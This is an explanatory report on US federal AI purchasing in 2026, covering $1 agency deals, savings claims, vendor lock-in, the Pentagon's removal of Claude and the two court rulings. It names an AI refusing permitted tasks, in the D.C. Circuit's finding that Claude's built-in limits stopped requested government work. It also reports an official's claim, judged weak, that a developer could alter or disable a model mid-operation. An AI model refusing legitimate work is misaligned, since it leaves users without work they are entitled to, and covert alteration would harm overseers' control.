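Agencies' next decisions will be better evidence of lock-in than the $1 price. If many of them drop a product or move work to a rival now that they have to pay, the $1 offers were mainly a trial. If nearly all of them stay, they may be locked in, or the product may be worth the money. According to Constantin, the Department of Health and Human Services said in October 2026 that it planned to award a contract for Claude without competition. Someone worried about lock-in would have predicted this, but the department also uses OpenAI's models, so it doesn't depend on Claude alone.

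Some evidence suggests that staff find the tools useful, though it comes from the sellers. Utah gave Claude's coding tool to 34 developers for a four-week pilot, and 71% reported saving at least 20 hours, or about an eighth of their working time, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). OpenAI says that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now produces most initial literature reviews in under 30 minutes instead of days or months. If these results are typical, agencies have a good reason to pay for the tools.

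On balance, the offers look like real trials that were also a cheap way to win customers. The terms did not bind agencies to a supplier, and the federal memo on buying AI tells them to avoid lock-in. Avoiding it will be harder when the OpenAI and Anthropic discounts end within a month of each other, around the start of 2029. GSA could use the timing to make the two companies compete for the next agreement, but by then agencies will have had more than three years to build their work around these products.

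### The savings claims

In September 2026, GSA said that OneGov had saved about $1.68 billion, including about $1.4 billion from AI agreements that had expanded AI access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. By late October, GSA put the programme's total savings at more than $1.8 billion.

A GSA spokesperson told Washington Technology that GSA calculates savings by taking the difference between the commercial list price and the price an agency paid, then multiplying it by the quantity bought. Where GSA has no transaction data, it adds savings reported by suppliers. For the invented agency above, this method would produce savings of $999,999 in the first year and $500,000 in the second, while the agency's spending would have risen by half a million dollars over those two years.

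This is what officials call cost avoidance, which means money that agencies would have spent if they had bought the same amount at the full price. It isn't money left over in anyone's budget. For office software that agencies were already buying, the method is fairly sensible, because they would probably have paid something near the old price. For AI it is much weaker. The claimed saving comes to $400 for each employee with access:

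$1.4 billion ÷ 3.5 million = $400

Agencies probably would not otherwise have paid $400 each for 3.5 million people, many of whom had never used such a tool at work. It is also unclear from the method how GSA counts quantity when one dollar covers a whole department. If it counts everyone who could log in, a large part of the $1.4 billion is a discount on licences that nobody used.

Like the count of GenAI.mil users, the 3.5 million figure doesn't show how many people use the tools regularly. It is also well above the number of federal civilian employees outside the Postal Service, which is somewhere over two million, so GSA must have included military staff or counted some people more than once. In May 2026 Smeltzer said that more than 120 orders had made AI available to about 3.4 million people. That averages roughly 28,000 people per order, so a few very large departments probably account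 for most of the total.

### How much civilian agencies use AI

The developers' own figures are better evidence of growth, but they don't show how large it was. About 90,000 federal employees were using ChatGPT in August 2025, according to The Decoder. By September 2026, OpenAI said more than a million government employees had access through its existing agreements. The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because the second counts access rather than use and may include state and local staff.

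Anthropic says that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude. Weekly users of Claude for Government rose about eightfold between February and October 2026, and use across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. The company didn't give the starting numbers, so the number of users added is unknown. Nearly all of this growth came while federal agencies could get Claude for $1, so demand at a higher price won't be clear until the 2027 figures are available.

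Still, growth on this scale is striking for a company that the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk. The federal government has a single price list for AI, but its agencies clearly don't act as a single buyer. GSA signed a two-year discount agreement with Anthropic while the company was still fighting the government in court.

Anthropic estimates that its new discount will save the government $1 billion. At 40% off, a saving of that size implies $2.5 billion of use at list price, of which governments would pay $1.5 billion:

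- $1 billion ÷ 0.40 = $2.5 billion of use at list price
- $2.5 billion − $1 billion = $1.5 billion paid to Anthropic

The savings estimate is therefore also a sales forecast. Spread evenly over 27 months, the forecast comes to about $167 million a quarter. That would be almost seven times the quarterly value of the Pentagon's prototype agreement at its full ceiling, but only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

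### USAi

GSA also runs USAi, a service that lets agencies compare models before choosing one. GSA launched it in August 2025 as a free, secure place to experiment, and more than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, according to MeriTalk. Staff can chat with several companies' models in one program, managers can see how people use the models, and programmers can connect an agency's software to different models through one API.

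An agency might give three models the same 200 letters from the public that its staff have already answered. It could then compare the models' drafts with the staff's replies and calculate each model's cost per letter. This is much more informative than a sales demonstration because it tests the models on the agency's own work. The agency can also repeat the test when a developer releases a new version.

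The shared API also makes it easier to switch models. An agency that connects its case system directly to one developer's model has to change that connection to use another. If it connects the system to USAi instead, switching takes less work, although the agency still has to check that its instructions produce good results with the new model. Staff who use the common chat program also get used to USAi rather than one company's product, which partly addresses Tillipman's worry about habit.

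GSA's free trial of USAi has ended. MeriTalk reports that on 1 September 2026 GSA's website began listing a platform fee for the service, in addition to the cost of using the models. GSA wants USAi to recover its costs. A GSA official said the agency aims to pass on its OneGov discounts and to handle purchasing and testing for USAi's customers, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026).

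GSA's neutral service may well be worth paying for, especially for a small agency with no AI specialists. But GSA began charging for it a month before OpenAI dropped its licence fee, and Google still charges agencies 47 cents. An agency that looks only at the fee now has a reason to go straight to one developer without comparing the alternatives.

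## Why changing supplier is hard

USAi makes it cheaper to connect an agency's software to a different model, but an agency that changes supplier usually has to replace much more than that connection. Lock-in is a state in which changing supplier costs so much that the buyer stays even when a better offer exists. It comes in degrees. Suppose an agency expects to need a system for another five years and would have to spend $12 million to move to a rival's product (invented figures). The move pays only if the rival is better or cheaper by more than $2.4 million a year:

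$12 million ÷ 5 years = $2.4 million a year

The current supplier can overcharge by up to that amount, or let its product fall behind by the same value, before the agency gains anything by leaving. If moving cost $1 million, that limit would fall to $200,000 a year.

### Where the costs come from

An army supply office might use a data platform to predict which trucks will need new parts. To change supplier, the office needs its records, which it probably still has in the original databases. It also needs the decisions that engineers made about those records, such as which column holds the serial number, when two entries describe the same truck, and who may reassign a truck. The platform stores those decisions in the supplier's own format. If a rival supplier can't read that format, its engineers have to make the decisions again, perhaps after the people who remember the reasons for them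 have left.

The contract determines how much of this work the office can take with it. If a clause promises the return of "all customer data", the office might receive spreadsheets that list trucks and locations without the links between them. The clause is far more useful if it also covers the data model, the permissions and any code written for the office, all in a documented format. The office can get such a clause most cheaply before it signs, while several suppliers are still competing for the contract.

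Staff then build workflows on the platform. A workflow might check stock every morning, draft an order for missing parts and send it to an officer for approval. A new supplier's software may offer the same functions under different names and with different limits, so someone has to rebuild and check each workflow. For example, when the Pentagon told its developers to stop using Claude, they stood to lose the agents they had created to sift through large amounts of data, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

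Prompts, the written instructions that a model receives, also tend to suit one product. A prompt that gets a one-line answer from one model may get a page from another. An agency's tests can also be too specific to the old model if staff wrote them to catch mistakes they had already seen. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that she expected a slightly higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, early in a change. Users who have learned to spot Claude's errors may miss the different ones its replacement makes.

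Security approval can take longer than the technical work. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. In the meantime, the agency either pays for both products or does without.

Finally, people have to learn the new system. One contractor said that the Pentagon's career IT staff hated the order to drop Claude because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Contracts rarely list retraining as a separate item, so it is easy to leave out when comparing bids. Retraining also costs the most among the heaviest users, who have built the most for themselves and are often the people colleagues ask for help.

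### Why a model is easier to replace than a platform

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that "it's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". That is plausible, because the platform finds records and checks permissions.

Some arithmetic shows how much difference the platform makes. Central Command's version of Maven, for example, drew on 179 data sources. If three models each needed a separate connection to every source, engineers would have to build and maintain 537 connections. With a platform in the middle, they need 182:

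- Without a platform: 3 × 179 = 537
- With a platform: 3 + 179 = 182

A platform makes its buyer less dependent on any one model but more dependent on the platform. Replacing one of the three models means redoing 179 connections in the first arrangement and only one in the second, while replacing the platform means redoing all 182. The count is crude, since a live radio feed takes more work to connect than a list of airfields and some connections could be reused, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion probably holds.

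Replacing a model that people have used for a long time also takes more work than the single connection suggests. Maven contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). One source told Reuters that Palantir would have to choose another model and rebuild parts of its software.

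### The removal of Claude

The Pentagon had to change AI supplier across its classified systems in 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use. Anthropic's model Claude had met the security requirements for those systems in late 2024.

Officials knew that removing Claude would be difficult. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted one as saying there would have to be "an orderly replacement". A day later, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quoted a senior Pentagon official who predicted that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle".

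On 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and that contractors had to stop using the products on defence work. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for critical activities with no viable alternative. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) adds that an exemption could extend beyond the 180 days.

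The deadline moved twice, as memos obtained by Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) show:

| Order | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | Six months | 27 August |
| Davies' first memo, 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| Davies' second memo, 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |

The Pentagon was slow to replace Anthropic's products at first. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the ones used in the Iran war, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In early June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems (Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026)).

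Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, estimated that the work was about 90% complete by 10 September. He said Palantir's systems, including Maven, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If he is right, the Pentagon's main AI system for commanders changed models within roughly four months of the order.

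The rest seems to have followed close to the final deadline. The Korean article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. If so, use ended at most 33 days after the deadline in Davies' first memo. The same article attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. On 11 October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, also said that the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's models.

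"Completed" is a fair description of the general migration, but there may be at least one exception. In June, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and a new presidential memorandum allowed a waiver for it, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026).

### Seven months of work and waiting

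The whole process took about seven months from the first memo, much less than the 12 to 18 months that Saunders gave for certification alone. One likely reason is that the Pentagon controls its own approval process, which newer suppliers say now takes under three months. The government therefore creates part of the difficulty of switching suppliers and can reduce it.

Agencies also spent a good part of the seven months waiting. The Air Force took seven weeks after Davies' second memo to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Some Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting on a settlement before the deadline. This was reasonable for an individual office, which might otherwise rebuild a system in May only to restore the old one in August.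 Contractors had a similar choice between moving fully to a rival and removing Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly.

Finding where Claude was used was a separate task from replacing it. Software companies often build on each other's products, so a contractor may not know that an application depends on Anthropic. The Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors on 9 July to report every use by 1 August and remove them all by 1 September. Breaking Defense points out that even producing an accurate inventory can be complicated. An agency that already had a list of the models inside its software could skip much of this work.

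### What replaced Claude, and at what cost

Palantir's Shyam Sankar said in an interview that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Open-weight models have trained parameters that others can download and run. People who build applications on Palantir's software pick the model themselves.

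Sankar said the change had "no operational impact". He also said that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth, so he had a strong reason to describe the switch as painless. Michael, who led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, told reporters that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both.

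Reports from lower-level staff and contractors were less positive, at least early on. In March, one official said that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand in Excel. An IT contractor called Claude the best model and said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. These complaints date from the first weeks, when the most disruption would be expected, and the models improved over the next six months. For the same reason, a preference for the newest ChatGPT over the version of Claude that the Pentagon had been using doesn't show that ChatGPT is better than the newest Claude.

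A blind test of the old and new models on the same past tasks would show whether performance changed, but the public evidence consists of impressions, mostly from people with a stake in the result. That evidence probably rules out a collapse in performance, but not a modest loss or a gain.

One official's experience suggests that the choice of model may matter less than what the model can connect to. The official pays for Claude at home and said it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of the GenAI.mil portal more than its models. The portal had no API access, no way for the official to build agents, and no connection to an email inbox. Claude was never on that portal, so the comparison isn't evidence of what the Pentagon lost, but it does show how much integration can affect a person's work, even if "four hours" is a guess.

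The financial cost is unclear. Saunders called it substantial but gave no figure, and Michael and Sankar do not mention it in their accounts. A full estimate would include the engineers' time, new licences, security reviews, and the hours staff spent working more slowly, minus what the Pentagon would have paid for Claude over the same months.

### One model, one platform

Michael thinks the original arrangement would have been a mistake even without the dispute. He said the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model", which might have fallen behind its competitors. He also said the leading model was changing every month or even every week, so the first priority was to have several.

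Signing more contracts would not have been enough to remove the risk of depending on one supplier. The Pentagon already had prototype agreements with four developers when the dispute began, but Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on its classified networks. An alternative supplier is useful in an emergency only if its model is already approved and has a working connection to the data.

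Government policy has moved toward using several vendors. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 replaced a Biden-era document that, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), had "fostered dangerous single-vendor dependencies". Claude was also the only such model for the first year of the Trump administration. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in advanced models from more than one vendor.

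The migration is strong evidence against the more alarming versions of the claim that government buyers are locked in, at least for models. It shows that the Pentagon could replace a widely used model in well under a year, on classified networks and during a war. A vendor that knows its customer can leave in seven months has less power over price and terms than one whose customer would need five years.

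The evidence about ordinary purchasing is weaker. Lock-in means staying with a product when a better offer exists, but many of Claude's users thought it was the better product. The Pentagon left because the Defense Secretary ordered it to, and one official said staff complied because "no one wants to end their career over this". A manager who merely thought a rival was 10% better could not have forced the same change, and might well have decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

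The Pentagon also kept its platform supplier, Palantir. The company's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March that its products would probably work with other language models (Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026)). That month the Pentagon moved to make Maven a permanent programme, which Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) describes as adopting Palantir as its main AI system after the falling-out with Anthropic. The Pentagon relied on Palantir to carry out the most important part of the migration, and Palantir's role grew as a result.

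If the Pentagon had to remove Palantir instead, it would lose both the software and the people best able to manage the transition. Michael's worry about a model that fails to keep up also applies to a platform. Platforms probably change more slowly than models, so the danger is less urgent, but a replacement would take longer to prepare.

### The White House memo on lock-in

Civilian agencies have written guidance on avoiding this situation. The budget office's director, Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tells them to consider lock-in at each stage of a purchase, from market research to the end of the contract. The memo, known as M-25-22, says that protections are necessary "to reduce the risk that switching vendors could become cost-prohibitive". They match the sources of switching costs fairly well:

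| Source of the cost | What the memo calls for | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Data in a supplier's format | Data and models that an agency or another vendor can reuse without expensive conversion | Rebuilding links and permissions that a rival's software handles differently |
| Workflows and custom code | Agency rights to code and models produced under the contract | Code that runs only on the old platform |
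| Tests suited to one model | Evaluation data that the agency defines and the vendor can't see | Rewriting the prompts |
| Staff and supplier know-how | Transfer of knowledge from the vendor | Time for people to learn a new product |
| Unclear or rising prices | Transparent licensing and pricing | A price that is clear but high |

The requirement for agency-controlled test data may be the most useful of these for language models. Whenever a new model appears, an agency with its own test set can repeat the kind of comparison that USAi offers and learn what it would gain or lose by switching. The Pentagon's public statements about Claude don't include that information.

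The memo also tells agencies to set ownership terms and to ban suppliers from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public government data without the agency's consent. Where practicable, agencies should decide in advance what would make them stop using a system, such as a price rise or worse performance. Once they decide not to extend a contract, they should work with the supplier on a plan for transferring the data. This planning begins late, so it depends on the rights the agency obtained at the start of the contract. Security approval is the main obstacle to switching that the memo doesn't reduce, because every new system still needs an authority to operate before use.

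The memo's pricing advice is hard to reconcile with enterprise agreements. A footnote suggests, but does not require, that agencies judging bids favour suppliers who avoid bulk pricing, minimum spending, exclusive discounts and similar incentives to concentrate spending on one vendor. The newer OneGov discounts from OpenAI and Anthropic partly follow this advice, since they require no minimum order. Palantir's agreement with the Army, however, centres on volume discounts, which encourage the Army to concentrate its spending on Palantir.

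The memo doesn't apply to that part of the Army's business, or to the classified systems that used Claude, because it exempts AI bought for national security systems. It also exempts the intelligence agencies and common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. The government's strongest protections against lock-in therefore don't cover the contracts where it probably depends most on its suppliers.

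The memo also applies only to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to options to extend older contracts that agencies take up after that date. The Army signed with Palantir two months earlier, and the first $1 offers also came before the cut-off. Agencies now buy much of their AI through new orders under older contract vehicles, and the rule on dates doesn't explicitly cover those orders.

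Whether agencies comply is harder to judge than what the text requires. Agencies had 270 days, until late December 2025, to update their purchasing procedures, but an updated procedure doesn't prove that a contract contains the right terms. GAO describes long-standing difficulty with data rights, which is a reason to expect uneven results. The Department of Health and Human Services plans to buy Claude without competition, but this doesn't show whether it is complying, because a sole-source contract can still include good exit terms.

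An auditor could start by checking a sample of contracts for the terms in the memo, but a practical trial would reveal more. The agency would export one small part of a live system, such as the records and workflows for a single office, and pay a second supplier to get it running. This would give the agency a rough estimate of the money and time needed to leave, while it could still negotiate better terms.

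## Who decides how a purchased model may be used

The cost of leaving a supplier matters most when the buyer and the supplier disagree about how the product may be used. AI developers sell their models with a usage policy that lists what customers agree not to do with them. A bank or a hospital usually accepts the policy or buys from someone else. In 2026 the Pentagon instead demanded the right to put models to "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the government tried to cut the company off from all federal business.

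For most work, an "any lawful use" clause and a developer's usage policy lead to the same result. They differ when the law allows something that the developer forbids. Suppose an agency can lawfully buy location records that phone apps have collected from millions of Americans. Its analysts could never read them all, but a model could turn them into a record of each person's movements. An "any lawful use" clause would let the agency do this until Congress or a court stopped it, whereas a policy against mass surveillance of Americans would put it in breach of contract. The "any lawful use" clause also affects who interprets the limits, because an agency's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful.

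Developers have three ways to restrict a model. They can train it to refuse certain requests, run software alongside it that detects and blocks them, or write the limits into a contract. The limits that Anthropic kept for the Pentagon were purely contractual, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The version of Claude for national security customers had monitoring software, but the software couldn't block anything. Anthropic also couldn't see the software's results or the Pentagon's prompts, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken the contract.

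### From two restrictions to an ultimatum

By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which roughly means weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Both restrictions were already in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and when it signed the 2025 prototype agreement.

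The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator. On 9 January, Hegseth's memo made "any lawful use" a standard Pentagon term, which made it harder for Michael to make an exception for one company.

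Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to an account that Anthropic's head of policy gave the court, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it accepted his terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. This formal finding lets an agency exclude a supplier's product from its systems and from its contractors' work on those systems.

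Hegseth also said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that it is too important to do without.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including activity unrelated to defence. The formal determination came on 3 March.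 The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Claude, which took about seven months.

### The orders to civilian agencies

Civilian agencies began dropping Anthropic within hours. GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its service for comparing models, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". In the following days, the Treasury removed Claude from its systems, the Department of Homeland Security planned to block Anthropic's tools at its firewall, and the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used the tools.

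These agencies mostly cited the president's order rather than any fault they had found in Claude. Central purchasing made compliance easier, because GSA could withdraw a model from every agency on USAi with one decision. Under hundreds of separate contracts, withdrawal would have taken longer, and some offices might have questioned the order.

The effects also spread to private companies. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers told the company they had doubts about the relationship. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with the military.

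In court, the Justice Department described a much narrower ban than the one Hegseth had announced. The law firm Wiley Rein reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* that government lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon. Contractors could even use it as a general tool to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all commercial activity with Anthropic. But a contractor that depended on the Pentagon had good reason to obey the ban before finding out whether it was legal.

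On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, suspended the orders while she considered the case. Civilian agencies could use Claude again, and Anthropic's sales to them grew quickly over the rest of the year. Lin did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

### The reasons on each side

Anthropic restricted the use of Claude in autonomous weapons because it did not think the model was reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. Its reason for restricting surveillance was mainly legal. It argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and also that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier if Anthropic was the wrong choice.

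The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said those decisions belonged to the president and the American people, not technology executives. The objection is serious because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a supplier's lawyers. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December meeting that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. If his account is accurate, his alarm at the idea is understandable.

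Still, the objection is stronger against a hidden restriction than a disclosed one. The Pentagon knew about both limits in advance, so it could plan around them or buy from another supplier for the tasks they covered.

Michael set out a second argument in a four-page memo on 2 March. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He also complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

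The claim about sabotage was weak. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it can't reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before use. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might corrupt a future version. That is possible in principle, but they conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other company's model, which left the question of whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic.

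### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. According to OpenAI's published account, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes. Under the contract, the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After the wording changed a few days later, the contract also ruled out intentional use for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI keeps its own safety software and has staff with security clearances involved.

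On paper, OpenAI's terms look close to what Anthropic wanted, but their limit on weapons is narrower. Anthropic would have forbidden Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare even if the law and Pentagon policy allowed it. OpenAI's clause applies only where the government's own rules already require a person to be in control. OpenAI's ban on surveillance is stronger, though much depends on how "intentional" is interpreted. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but he had just lost the business to OpenAI and was not a neutral judge. Technical safeguards can also stop a prohibited request that nobody reports, which Anthropic's contract terms could not.

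Less is known about the terms for Google and xAI. Both agreed in May 2026 to "lawful operational use" of their models on classified networks, and Google's contract reportedly resembles OpenAI's. Without the full contracts, outsiders can't tell whether either company kept any restrictions beyond existing law.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had used two different statutes against Anthropic, so the company had to bring two cases, which it filed on 9 March. The case in California challenged the designation under section 3252 of title 10 and the orders from Trump and Hegseth. The other went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because only that court can hear challenges under section 4713 of title 41, which comes from a 2018 law on supply-chain security.

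The California court ruled first, on 27 August, when Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech. She applied the usual test for retaliation under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. She found that Anthropic had spoken on a matter of public concern, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to show that it would have done the same thing even if Anthropic had not spoken.

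Government lawyers said the Pentagon would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in private, because it would have seen the same risk. Lin was not persuaded. The Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for about two years and first spoke of a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology in the orders themselves. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "I think we are very close here", which would be a strange thing to write to a company he seriously suspected of planning sabotage.

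The email is strong evidence against the sabotage theory, but it doesn't prove retaliation for speech. It also fits a simpler explanation, that Hegseth used the designation as leverage to get the contract term he wanted. That would also be a misuse of a security law, but a different kind of misuse from retaliation.

Lin also ruled against the government on other grounds. Anthropic had not received the warning and chance to respond that due process requires, and it could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about how much control Anthropic had over Claude. The law required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but he only asserted that there were none. Pentagon rules also called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

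Although Anthropic won in part, Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit reached nearly the opposite result by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object. Anthropic (2026) had told the court in its brief that it received the determination itself on 19 March, ten days after suing.

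| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Actions under review | The orders from Trump and Hegseth, and the first designation | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | To obtain a contract term it considered essential |
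| Does a risk require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Was there fair notice? | No | Yes |
| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The Pentagon |

The courts differed partly because they reviewed different measures. Lin considered a ban across the whole government and a boycott by private companies, and the government could not easily defend either as a way to protect military systems. The D.C. Circuit considered the narrower exclusion from Pentagon supply chains, an area where judges usually defer most to the military. It had already been cautious in April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judges managing the supply of AI during a war.

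The courts also read the facts differently. According to Stanciuc, the D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Lin discussed one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and gave it little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Unwanted refusals are a real defect in a military tool and a better reason to reject Claude than the theory of sabotage, but an agency can reject a product without declaring its maker a security risk.

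### Does a supply-chain risk need a hostile supplier?

The legal question with the widest consequences is whether a company can be a "supply chain risk" without meaning any harm. Section 3252 defines the term as the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging a national security system, "maliciously" giving it an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting it. Lin concluded that Congress meant covert attacks, so a company that openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary in that sense, even if it is stubborn or annoying.

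Section 4713 has similar wording, but it refers to "any person" instead of "an adversary", and its list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". The two courts could therefore reach different conclusions about intent without contradicting each other on the law.

The D.C. Circuit's majority relied heavily on dictionary meanings. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow something. On that reading, a developer that restricts what its model will do is manipulating the model to deny the Pentagon some uses of it, whatever the developer's reasons.

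Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law against "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She had hinted at this view at the hearing in May, saying, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

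The text gives some support to both readings. Courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list by the words before it, and "sabotage" and "maliciously" both suggest bad intent. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which could mean that the others don't require malice. The majority's reading also makes some practical sense, because a system that stops working in battle is equally dangerous whatever its supplier intended.

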